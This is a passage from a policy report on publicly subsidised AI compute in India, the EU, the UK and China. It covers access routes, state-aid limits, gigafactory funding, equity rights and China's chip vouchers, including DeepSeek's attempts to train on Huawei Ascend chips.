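The ministry argues for buying more GPUs because it expects demand to grow. Abhishek Singh, a ministry official, argued in March 2026 that India might need up to 200,000 GPUs as AI reaches millions of users (Priyadarshini, 2026, *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*). He could be right, but chips bought now may be outdated by the time those users arrive.

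### Money released

By 9 February 2026, IndiaAI had received Rs 400.94 crore, according to veda.ng's account of a ministerial answer in the Rajya Sabha. This was 3.9% of the Rs 10,371.92 crore ceiling, almost two years into a five-year programme.

The annual budgets were also far below the ceiling. The ministry spent Rs 19.24 crore on the mission in the financial year 2024–25, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). It budgeted Rs 2,000 crore for 2025–26, cut that to Rs 800 crore during the year, and budgeted Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27. A parliamentary committee found that the ministry had used only 32% of its 2025–26 funds by 31 December 2025 (Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Misses Fellowship Targets and Faces Budget Cuts, Reveals Parliamentary Panel*). The ministry replied that it had taken "a calibrated implementation approach" to make the best use of the money.

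Spending is low partly because the government pays only when developers use the GPUs, which protects taxpayers if demand is lower than forecast. The portal lists Rs 1,325.87 crore of subsidy, more than three times the cash IndiaAI had received by February, so much of it was probably committed but not yet paid.

### What the supported models achieved

The mission had chosen 20 proposals for foundation models by July 2026, and developers had released five of them, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. Sarvam launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Sachdeva noted in *India's AI problem isn't ambition, it's absorption* that Sarvam published them as open weights in February. Other recipients launched a speech model, a video generator and models for several Indian languages.

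Some of these models beat leading foreign ones on regional tasks, especially document understanding, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. That is useful in a country with so many languages, but it does not make them equal to the world's best models in general ability. Rhodium concluded that India's attempts to build frontier models from scratch had run into major obstacles.

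Three more models followed in November 2026. Soket AI's EKA-1 has 26 billion parameters and learned from 7.5 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 26 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 operations

On the same assumptions as for Sarvam's award, this would take about 1.1 million H100 hours and cost roughly Rs 17 crore at Rs 153 an hour. A 40% subsidy would save Soket about Rs 7 crore on the final training run, though failed runs and experiments would add to the bill. Soket's founder told Inc42 that the company had separately asked the government for Rs 14.5 crore to prepare data (*Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models*). Data for a model of this size can cost as much as machine time.

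ZenteiQ trained the other two models on Google's AI chips through Google Cloud. The portal lists some of these chips alongside its GPUs, so the scheme may have supplied them.

It is hard to say which of these models would exist without the subsidy. Sarvam could also raise money from private investors, and the government picked it partly because it looked likely to succeed. A fairer test would compare the developers the government chose with those it narrowly rejected. The mission had received 506 proposals by the end of April 2025, so officials should have enough rejected applicants to find out how many built their models anyway.

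## Public supercomputers for startups in the EU and the UK

Startups in the European Union and the United Kingdom can use public supercomputers for free, whereas most startups on India's portal pay part of the cost. The EU offers computing time to any small AI company that qualifies. The UK picks a few startups it considers strategically important, and may ask for a chance to invest in them later.

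The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body in Luxembourg, runs the EU's supercomputer programme and buys the machines together with 37 participating states. It had selected 19 sites as "AI factories" by March 2026, according to its *High-Performance Computing* (2026). An AI factory is a supercomputing centre with hardware suited to AI, plus data, training courses and engineers who help users. The largest should each have around 25,000 advanced AI processors. Some AI factories had not opened by July 2026.

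### How a startup gets time on an AI factory

Companies can apply through three routes, depending on how much time they need:

| Route | GPU-hours | Length of grant | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days after a cut-off date |

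The size of a Playground grant and the lower limit for Fast Lane come from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by the Czech computing centre IT4I, and may have changed since.

Playground is for beginners. Staff check that the applicant is eligible and the project is technically feasible, then grant time in the order applications arrive, with no competition (EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025)). Fast Lane also works in order of arrival, but EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes it as being for people who already know how to use a supercomputer. A startup that used all 50,000 GPU hours over three months could run about 23 GPUs continuously.

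Large Scale applicants must justify their request to expert reviewers. Applications close twice a month, so a startup that just misses a cut-off waits about two weeks for the next one and then up to two more weeks for an answer. That is still faster than India's committee, which can take about 40 days. These times are targets, and actual waits may be longer.

The machines also have monthly limits. On MareNostrum 5, in Spain, one project could request up to 4,644,864 GPU-hours but use only 339,000 a month, according to a copy of the official call in Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*. Using the full amount at that rate would take almost 14 months, longer than any grant lasts, so the practical maximum is about 4.1 million GPU-hours, or 464 GPUs running for a year. But MareNostrum and the GPU section of LUMI, in Finland, were closed to new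 projects because of exceptionally high demand, according to the call.

Machine time is free for small and medium-sized AI companies, including startups, that use it for innovation. Other companies pay for what they use (LUMI's *Access calls for AI factories*). In EU law, a small or medium-sized company has fewer than 250 employees and stays below a limit on turnover or assets. Applicants must be in an EU country or one of many associated countries. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list the UK among the countries whose companies can use the EU's share of machines bought before 2020.

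In return, users generally agree to acknowledge the machine in their publications, help with events that publicise the results and submit a final report. Large Scale users also submit a progress report. These general conditions do not require a startup to publish its model, test it for safety or give the public any rights to it, so the EU gains much less control over the product than South Korea's ministry does.

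### Why half of each machine is harder to give away

The EU can pay up to half the cost of buying and running an AI factory's supercomputer, according to the Council of the EU's *Boosting AI with supercomputers*. The host country pays the rest, and the two share the computing time in line with their contributions. On some older, smaller machines, EuroHPC JU manages only 35% of the computing time (EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*).

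Startups cannot use all of the EU's half. Under a policy from June 2025, companies on the three routes can receive up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's time (EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025)). On one of the largest machines, that would be:

25,000 processors × 50% × 30% = 3,750 processors

This is 15% of the machine, or about 33 million processor-hours a year. Countries could add to it from their own half, but state-aid law makes this difficult.

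EU treaties generally forbid a member state to give selected companies an advantage that distorts competition and affects trade between member states. Otherwise, a rich country could subsidise its own firms until their rivals elsewhere went out of business. Free machine time counts as an advantage, just as cash does. A startup that receives 50,000 GPU-hours saves $280,000 at the price of $5.60 per GPU-hour that Sastry and colleagues used.

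The EU's ban on state aid covers aid from national governments, not money awarded directly by an EU body. In *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), a study of Poland by the think tank Interface, Marek Kasztelnik, who coordinates the GAIA AI factory at the Cyfronet computing centre in Kraków, explained that an EU act exempts the EU's half of each machine from the state-aid rules. Cyfronet can therefore already give startups free computing time from that half. For the other half, Poland first needs a national scheme that complies with the rules, and it did not have one when Interface did its research.

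Suppose a Polish factory has 1,000 GPUs. The EU's half is 500, and under the 30% limit startups could use up to 150 of those for free, or 15% of the whole machine. Poland could use its own 500 for university research or rent them to companies at the market price, which would not count as aid.

Kasztelnik thought other countries could have the same problem. Interface relied only on this operator's account and did not compare countries, so it is unclear how much capacity the rules affect. Interface recommended that the European Commission and national governments write a common template for national schemes. Poland does not yet have a scheme, so startups do not know who will choose the recipients of the national half.

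### The plan for gigafactories

The EU also wants much larger facilities, which it calls AI gigafactories. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended EuroHPC JU's founding law in January to allow them. A gigafactory should be able to develop very large models and run them for many users. It should have at least three to four times as many of the most advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories.

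Private companies will pay for most of a gigafactory. The EU can contribute up to 17% of the cost of the computing hardware, and one or more countries must contribute at least as much as the EU. If the hardware cost €3 billion, the bill could look like this:

| Who pays | Amount | Share of hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €510 million | 17% |
| Host country | €510 million | 17% |
| Private consortium | €1,980 million | 66% |

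The EU and the host country would each receive 17% of the machine time. The consortium would also pay the running costs of the whole facility, so it would have to recover the cost of public users' electricity from its own customers.

The EU can either contribute to the hardware at the start, in which case EuroHPC JU owns part of it for at least five years, or promise to buy machine time of equivalent value. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written before the competition opened, say that payments for machine time would normally be spread over about five years. Buying time this way protects the public better if the gigafactory opens late or closes early, but the consortium has to borrow more to build it.

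The EU's share of the computing time will be free for public bodies, the innovation work of small companies and scale-ups (startups that are growing fast), and companies doing certain EU-funded research. EuroHPC JU can also hold a competition for projects that develop open frontier models and give the winners free time. The winners would have to make their models widely available to European public authorities, scientists and businesses, which ordinary users of AI factories do not have to do.

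The law gives public funders more power over the facility itself. Each gigafactory must have a body of representatives from the Commission and the countries that helped pay for the facility. The consortium needs this body's approval before it changes the gigafactory's ultimate owner, significantly changes its purpose or moves critical equipment out of the EU. The body can also block access agreements with foreign organisations that could threaten the EU's interests. These terms are public, unlike those for South Korea's computing centre.

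The contract with each gigafactory must also set a standard of service. The operator must submit an annual audit report with data on how recipients used the EU's computing time. This should make idle capacity easier to find than it has been in India, if EuroHPC JU publishes the results.

State-aid law has also influenced the selection process. National governments help pay for the gigafactories but have no role in evaluating bids, because if a government helped choose the winner, its money would look more like national aid to a favoured company. EuroHPC JU warned that even a government's decision to fund only projects located entirely in its own country might raise this problem. A minister who wants a local consortium to win must therefore promise the money first and accept whichever consortium the EU selects.

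### Repeated delays

EuroHPC JU opened the competition on 30 July 2026 and has not yet chosen any winners. It divided the gigafactories into two groups, or lots:

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per project | Up to €500 million | Up to €1 billion |
| Current deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

A Lot 1 gigafactory starts with at least 25,000 advanced processors and grows to at least 75,000 in a second phase, according to Agence Europe. The Lot 2 projects are larger, with about 100,000 processors each, according to press reports in May cited by Interface.

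The original deadline was 12 November. By 22 October no consortium had submitted a bid, and the deadline moved to 3 December (Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026)). The lack of bids was weak evidence of low interest, because companies often bid for large tenders at the last moment. In November EuroHPC JU postponed Lot 1 to February so that governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). It then gave Lot 2 bidders until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

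Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, called the delay in November "very regrettable" but said that member states had asked for it. She hoped that projects could begin within a year. The Commission had expected four or five proposals in an earlier call for ideas but received 77, covering 60 sites (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026)). Expressing interest required little of companies, whereas a bid commits them to investing billions of euros.

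Public money may also fall short. If all seven projects received the maximum, the EU would spend:

4 × €500 million + 3 × €1 billion = €5 billion

Governments would have to match this with another €5 billion. By the end of July, 18 of them had promised about €3 billion and the other nine had promised nothing, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The matching rule would then limit the EU's contribution to about €3 billion. The Dutch government explained that its budget had no room for the commitment and that it did not want to reserve so much capacity in advance.

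The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027, and a gigafactory should start operating within 18 months of signing its contracts. Even without further delays, startups are unlikely to use one before the second half of 2028.

### What Polish startups wanted

For a study of Poland published in July 2026, Interface interviewed ten organisations, for about 45 minutes each, to find out what would make public computing useful to startups. Five were startups (three in healthcare, one in space and one in defence), four were industry associations or research bodies, and one was Cyfronet, the supercomputer operator in Kraków.

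| What interviewees raised | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Storing and processing data in Europe | 10 |
| Cost of compute | 7 |
| Security of intellectual property | 6 |
| Shortage of usable data | 6 |
| Bureaucracy and slow access | 5 |
| A managed system instead of direct access to a bare machine | 5 |
| Help from local staff | 5 |
| Moving software between providers | 4 |
| Isolation from other users that would pass an outside audit | 3 |

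All ten interviewees mentioned data storage in Europe, but usually as a requirement of certain regulated industries, not as a need of their own. Most of the counts also combine startups with organisations that would not use the machines to build products, so the three interviewees who wanted audited isolation might include most of the startups or only a few. The count for cost is clearer, because all five startups called it an important constraint.

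Neither of Poland's two AI factories had opened, so the interviewees were describing what they expected to need. Interface concluded that demand from such companies is real. Five interviews can show that some startups have a use for public compute, but not how many do or how much they would use.

For some of these companies, intellectual property mostly means data. One founder attributed up to 95% of the company's value to data it had collected and labelled. The company first tried data centre services but then bought its own machines, mainly because of cost but also to protect the data. Cyfronet says it claims no share of its users' intellectual property and separates their computing and storage. Interface wanted operators to put such promises in standard contracts that startups can read before they apply.

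The same founder was concerned that public centres offer no service level agreement, a contract that sets terms such as how often a system must be available and how quickly staff must respond to a failure. A cloud company that breaks such an agreement typically owes its customer a credit. A startup with a free grant and no agreement could claim little if the supercomputer broke down for a month before a product launch.

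The concern about bureaucracy may be easier to resolve. Another founder wanted a decision within two to four weeks, and EuroHPC JU already aims to decide within that time on all three routes. Startups may not know this, or may doubt that the centres will meet their targets.

Four of the five startups mainly wanted to train models, which suits temporary grants, and the fifth mainly wanted to run them. One founder pointed out that training is expensive for a month or two, whereas a finished product may need machines around the clock for years. Cyfronet expects successful companies to move to a commercial cloud or their own hardware at that stage, which would free its machines for new startups. It is therefore important that the companies can transfer their software to other systems.

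### Why cloud software may not run on a supercomputer

A commercial cloud and a research supercomputer can contain the same GPUs but work very differently. A cloud customer rents machines and controls them almost as if it owned them. Its software can request more machines at any time through an API, a set of commands that one program can send to another. Engineers usually package their code in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. A tool called Kubernetes starts the containers, restarts any that fail and adds more when demand rises.

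Many research groups share a typical supercomputer. A user submits a short file to a queue, requesting, say, 64 GPUs for 24 hours. A scheduling program starts the job when enough GPUs are free and stops it when the time runs out. This keeps expensive hardware busy, but it suits long calculations better than a service that has to answer customers immediately.

Consider a startup that has built software on a commercial cloud to find tumours in medical scans. To train its model on a supercomputer, its engineers might have to:

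- save the model's progress regularly, so that a new job can continue when the previous one reaches its time limit;
- convert their containers, because Docker, the most common container software, often needs administrator rights that shared machines do not give users;
- copy the scans to the centre's storage and rewrite code that relied on the cloud company's databases;
- download all the software they need in advance, if the machines that run jobs have no internet connection.

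The GPUs may also differ. LUMI uses AMD chips and AMD's ROCm software, while MareNostrum 5 uses Nvidia chips and CUDA. Popular tools for building models work with both, so a startup with ordinary code may need to make only small changes. A startup that has written its own CUDA code to speed up training may have to rewrite and retest it.

Adapting code uses up time on the grant. Suppose the startup has 50,000 GPU-hours on Fast Lane and spends the first three of its 13 weeks adapting its code. It then has to run 30 GPUs continuously, instead of 23, to use all its hours before they expire. It would do better to adapt the code first, during a Playground grant.

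The four interviewees who raised portability wanted public centres to support standard containers and copy the APIs of commercial clouds, and Interface agreed. In April 2026 EuroHPC JU launched a platform that gives users a single point of access to its supercomputers, and it plans to add the AI factories later. This should make it easier to apply for and manage machine time, but it will not make CUDA code run on AMD chips.

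### Britain's offer and its right to invest

The UK has put its programme for startups under Sovereign AI, a £500 million government unit that invests in young AI companies. The unit also allocates time on the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

A startup can receive up to one million GPU-hours at no charge, equivalent to running 114 GPUs for a year. Applicants must do substantial AI research and development in the UK. Officials consider the project's importance to the country, the company's potential to grow, the quality and ambition of the research, and the need for that much compute (Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*). Recipients undergo background checks and must obey the law, including copyright law. The application round has closed.

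The first six recipients, announced in April 2026, were Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Their projects range from models of brain disease to coding software for defence companies. Sovereign AI agreed a right of first refusal on future investment with "a number of" them, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The government wants the public to benefit financially if companies succeed with its help.

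A right of first refusal lets its holder take a deal before someone else can. Suppose a startup uses one million GPU-hours to train a promising model. A private fund then offers to invest £10 million in return for 10% of the company. Before accepting, the startup has to offer Sovereign AI the same deal. Sovereign AI can then:

- pay the £10 million and receive the 10% stake; or
- decline, in which case the private fund can invest.

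If Sovereign AI invests £10 million for a 10% stake and the company later sells for £500 million, the stake will be worth £50 million, a profit of £40 million. If the company fails, taxpayers lose the £10 million and the cost of the compute.

The right is valuable because it lets Sovereign AI wait to see what the startup achieves and then invest at a price that a professional investor was willing to pay. It does not give the government any shares in exchange for machine time. It is worthless if the startup never needs more money, and it may not cover a sale of the whole company.

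It could also make raising money harder. A private fund might spend months studying a startup and then lose the deal to the government. Some funds may decide not to look at these startups, or may offer a lower price. The effect depends on terms the government has not published, such as how long the right lasts and whether Sovereign AI can take all of an investment or only part of it. A right to buy a fifth of the shares on offer, for instance, would leave private investors with most of the deal.

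### Requests for 67 million hours

Sovereign AI received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in its first three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Spread over a year, that is:

67,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 7,650 GPUs

Isambard-AI, the UK's largest public AI supercomputer, has 5,448 GPUs. If it ran nonstop and no one else used it, it would take about 17 months to deliver those GPU-hours. University researchers and others also use it, so startups can have only part of its capacity.

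In June Sovereign AI doubled the compute available to startups, but did not say how many hours were available before or after. As a rough guide, if each of the first six recipients got the full million GPU hours, the six million hours would occupy about 685 GPUs for a year. That is 13% of Isambard-AI's GPUs and 9% of the compute startups requested.

In April the government expected to allocate compute worth "tens of millions of pounds" during the year. At $5.60 an hour, the 67 million GPU-hours requested would cost $375 million, or about £280 million. Even with twice the compute, Sovereign AI will probably have to turn down most of the requests.

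However, the requests overstate what startups would pay for. An applicant loses nothing by asking for more free hours than it needs, and some projects may be weak. In India, where most users pay over half the price, most of the subsidised GPUs were not in use. India and the UK differ in many other ways, but British officials could learn more about real demand by publishing how many of the granted hours startups use.

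### Whether the state should share in the profits

Kasztelnik told Interface that Cyfronet does not want shares in the startups it helps. Polish startups have difficulty raising venture capital, and investors who provide it usually take a stake. Free compute lets founders develop a product for longer before they have to sell part of their company.

There are also practical reasons not to take a stake in the startups. Cyfronet's staff know how to run supercomputers but not how to value companies. For small grants, the legal fees alone could cancel out the benefit of a stake. A Playground grant of 5,000 GPU-hours is worth about $28,000, and lawyers could easily charge that much to negotiate an investment agreement. If the startup succeeds, the public still gains through taxes, jobs and better products.

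The British option makes more sense for large awards. One million GPU-hours are worth about $5.6 million, and Sovereign AI gives them to a handful of companies that could become very valuable. Founders and private investors would otherwise keep almost all of the profit from a model that taxpayers helped train. A startup might also move abroad after it succeeds and pay little UK tax. Because Sovereign AI pays the same price as a private investor, founders give up no more of their company than they would have anyway.

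But the EU also gives some companies millions of GPU-hours without asking for a stake, so size does not fully explain the difference. EuroHPC JU aims to help many companies across Europe, while Sovereign AI acts more like an investor looking for a few companies that will succeed.

That role could create a conflict of interest. Once Sovereign AI owns shares in a startup, it has a financial reason to give that company more machine time than a competitor with a better project. Independent reviewers could reduce the risk by allocating machine time without knowing which applicants Sovereign AI had invested in.

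A right of first refusal is an indirect way to repay taxpayers for compute, since the government earns nothing unless it invests more money. India's reported deal with Sarvam, for debt that converts into shares, is more direct because taxpayers can profit without a second investment. But it requires founders to give up part of their company in exchange for compute, which Cyfronet wants to spare them.

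## China's compute vouchers and pressure to use domestic chips

Chinese cities subsidise compute much as India does, by paying part of the bill when a developer rents it from a cloud company. Some pay a larger share if the developer uses Chinese chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Chinese government wants its AI industry to stop depending on these imports.

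The cities' compute vouchers usually work as refunds. A developer rents computing from a cloud company and pays the bill, then claims the refund by sending its contract, invoices and usage records to the city. Terms vary by location. Jiangxi province, for example, requires claims to go through its own platform for allocating compute.

### Who can claim in Beijing

Beijing's 2026 voucher rules are open to software, manufacturing and technology service companies registered in the city, and to a class of research institutes that officials call "new-type R&D institutions". Each applicant picks one of four categories:

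| Category | Maximum share of the bill | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Research institutes working on topics such as AI agents, robots or AI for science | 50% | 30 million yuan |
| Projects with computing contracts of at least 20 million yuan | 20% | 5 million yuan |
| Open-source projects | 20% | 1 million yuan |
| AI models and agents newly registered in 2026 | 10% | 300,000 yuan |

Beijing's 2024 rules paid up to 20%, capped at 2 million yuan a year. The caps for research institutes and large contracts are higher than that, but the caps for open-source projects and newly registered models are lower. Even the higher caps limit what large developers gain. A company in the second category reaches its cap with a bill of 25 million yuan, so if it spends 100 million, the city pays at most 5% of the bill.

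The cloud company and the applicant must not share owners, directors or profits. Otherwise, a developer could rent chips from its own subsidiary at an inflated price and claim a refund on the difference. The voucher covers only AI computing, not storage or networking. Support from all levels of government cannot exceed 50% of the approved cost.

Beijing's city government reimburses startups after they buy compute, so they must first pay the full amount themselves. For open-source projects, the city is trying a simpler method in which cloud platforms submit the usage records and developers do not have to apply.

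Beijing's city government also refuses to subsidise equipment that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using. This would let the city stop subsidising a foreign chip as soon as a national agency warned against it, although the rule does not name any manufacturer.

Districts may run their own schemes. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, a technology zone in the south-east of the city, refunds 30% of a company's GPU rental, up to 20 million yuan a year, according to its *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南*.

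### What Shanghai checks

Shanghai's 2025 measures set aside 600 million yuan for compute vouchers, which normally cover up to 30% of a developer's compute rental costs. Extra district funding can raise this to as much as 100% for up to a year.

Shanghai asks applicants for unusually detailed evidence of use. They must list every computing job, with start and end times to the second, and bring the original log files for reviewers to check. The sample form in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) describes a company that rented 128 chips for 90 days and used 10,190 of the 11,520 available chip-days, about 88%. Applicants must also submit an auditor's report and promise to repay the subsidy if officials find a breach.

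India's published figures do not allow this kind of check, though even Shanghai's logs do not show how much work each chip did.

The commission's sample forms list Nvidia's A100, H100 and A800 as well as Huawei's Ascend 910B, so Shanghai apparently still subsidises the rental of foreign chips. It separately encourages the use of domestic chips by paying up to 10% of the cost of installing them in new computing facilities.

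### A voucher in Wenzhou

Wenzhou, a city in Zhejiang province, gives developers a financial incentive to choose Chinese chips. Under the city's August 2025 AI policy, districts generally refund up to 30% of the cost of "autonomous" computing, meaning computing on domestic technology, and up to 10% for other computing. Each company, university or research institute can claim up to 500,000 yuan a year. The policy runs until the end of 2027.

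Suppose a startup has a computing bill of 1.2 million yuan (about $180,000) and its district pays the maximum rate:

Domestic chips: 1,200,000 × 30% = 360,000 yuan refunded, 840,000 left to pay

Other chips: 1,200,000 × 10% = 120,000 yuan refunded, 1,080,000 left to pay

If domestic chips do the job for the same price, choosing them saves the startup an extra 240,000 yuan. They could cost up to about 29% more for the same work and still be cheaper for the startup, because it pays 70% of the bill for domestic chips and 90% of the bill for other chips (0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.29).

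The advantage disappears for larger customers:

| Annual bill | Refund for domestic chips | Refund for other chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million yuan | 360,000 yuan | 120,000 yuan |
| 3 million yuan | 500,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan |
| 5 million yuan or more | 500,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |

At $5.60 per GPU-hour, the price Sastry and colleagues used, 5 million yuan would rent about 15 H100s for a year. Wenzhou's voucher may therefore influence a small company that adapts existing models, but it gives a developer training a large model no reason to switch.

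### Cheaper power and rules for data centres

Other policies put more pressure on the companies that run data centres. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* named ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the beneficiaries. The discount lowered the price to about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to Tom's Hardware. It is unclear whether the provinces still offer it.

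Companies had complained that Chinese chips used too much power. Wccftech, citing the same report, reported that they were 30% to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits. A chip that is 50% less efficient needs twice as much electricity to do the same work, so halving the price of electricity cancels the extra cost.

The central government has also restricted which chips data centres can buy. In August 2025 officials were telling operators to get at least half their chips from domestic manufacturers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. That November, Reuters reported a stricter rule that new data centres with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them (Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded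 data centres* (2025)). Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

The government had not announced this rule publicly, as eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* noted, and Reuters relied on two unnamed sources. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) mentioned the ban a year later and did not suggest that the government had lifted it.

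Private companies have also found Nvidia chips harder to get. The Chinese government has withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has also required data centres abroad to have a licence to provide Chinese customers with large amounts of computing power. Such centres had supplied roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies.

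### DeepSeek's failed training runs in 2025

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that it said had cost far less to train than its American rivals. Chinese officials then encouraged the company to train R1's successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to press reports that August.

DeepSeek had persistent technical problems with Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent a team of engineers to its office to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference (running finished models). R2 missed its planned May release.

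This account comes from unnamed sources. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) credited it to Reuters, while TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* credited it to the Financial Times. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, also blamed Huawei's chips for the delay.

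The chips may not have been the only cause. TrendForce also cited a Chinese outlet that blamed poor training data and a shortage of advanced GPUs, and it pointed to an earlier Reuters report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with R2's performance.

The officials were encouraging DeepSeek to use a private company's chips. There is no indication that the state gave DeepSeek the chips or paid for them, so this was not government supply. Unlike a US defence contractor given unfit government equipment, DeepSeek had no contract under which it could ask the officials for more time or money, so it bore the cost of the delay.

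### Why training is harder to move than inference

Critics of Ascend attributed such problems to unstable chips, slow links between chips, and weak software. All three matter more in training than in inference.

A company running a finished model can divide its users among many small groups of chips, so that if one group fails, the others keep working. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model for weeks, and one failure can stop them all until engineers restart from the last saved copy. If each chip fails once every 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure about every five hours. With chips that fail once every 10,000 hours, the cluster has a failure every hour and may spend much of its time restarting.

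The chips also have to exchange results constantly, because each holds only part of the model or works on part of the data. Slow links between them leave expensive processors idle. When a Chinese team measured a training run on Ascend chips in 2026, communication took up 52% of the chips' working time.

The software problem arises because developers have spent years writing and tuning much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's software, whereas Ascend chips use Huawei's CANN. Popular tools can hide some of the difference, but someone has to adapt them first. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) examined an Ascend version of vLLM, a common program for running models. The Ascend version's developers had to rewrite or replace large parts of the original, and it supported only some of the features available on Nvidia chips. Startups face a similar but smaller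 problem when they move CUDA code to the AMD chips in Europe's LUMI supercomputer.

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) gives an idea of the cost. Its engineers, who made the measurement of communication time, were training DeepSeek's V4-Pro further on Ascend 910C chips. With published open-source settings, the chips spent only 11.67% of their theoretical peak speed on the model's calculations. The engineers then:

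- changed how they divided the model among the chips;
- coordinated the AI chips better with the ordinary processors that direct them;
- rewrote kernels, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on a chip.

One rewritten kernel ran almost 12 times as fast, though the most important ones typically improved by 10% to 25%. Overall, the chips reached 34.22% of their peak speed, so a job that would have taken 100 days could finish in about 34. The 34.22% figure is close to the 30% that Sastry and colleagues assumed for an H100, although the two chips have different peak speeds.

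A voucher does not pay for this engineering. If an engineer costs 50,000 yuan a month, the Wenzhou startup's extra 240,000 yuan would pay for less than five months of one engineer's work. Without that work, the startup might need nearly three times as many chip-hours, which would cost far more than the voucher saves.

### DeepSeek's models in 2026

DeepSeek now uses Ascend on a large scale to run its models. It had adapted V4 to run on Ascend by the time it released the model in April 2026, according to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026). On 1 December it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models, which supports both Ascend and Nvidia chips. The version for Ascend 950 chips already handles large-scale user traffic for V4.1-Flash, a newer model, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference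 code* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. DeepSeek says each chip earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices.

It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Huawei said that DeepSeek used its chips for some of the training (Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*), but Quartz noted that the split between Huawei and Nvidia was unknown. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a method for overlapping communication with computation that its engineers tested on both Huawei and Nvidia chips, but they published only the version for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

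In June a group that included Huawei and the Shenzhen institute announced that it had completed post-training of V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). Post-training teaches an existing model to follow instructions or do particular tasks. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns from a body of text. V4's pre-training used more than 32 trillion tokens.

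The group updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, so Ascend chips can handle training on a model of that size. In the institute's tests, the training raised the model's average score on planning and optimisation problems from 70% to 77%. But post-training normally uses much less data than pre-training, so this success is weaker evidence that Ascend chips could train such a model from scratch.

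DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950s as the main chips for training its next model, V5, in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to unnamed industry sources cited by a Chinese newspaper. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek and Huawei had already prepared some of the software together on a system of 128 Ascend 950s.

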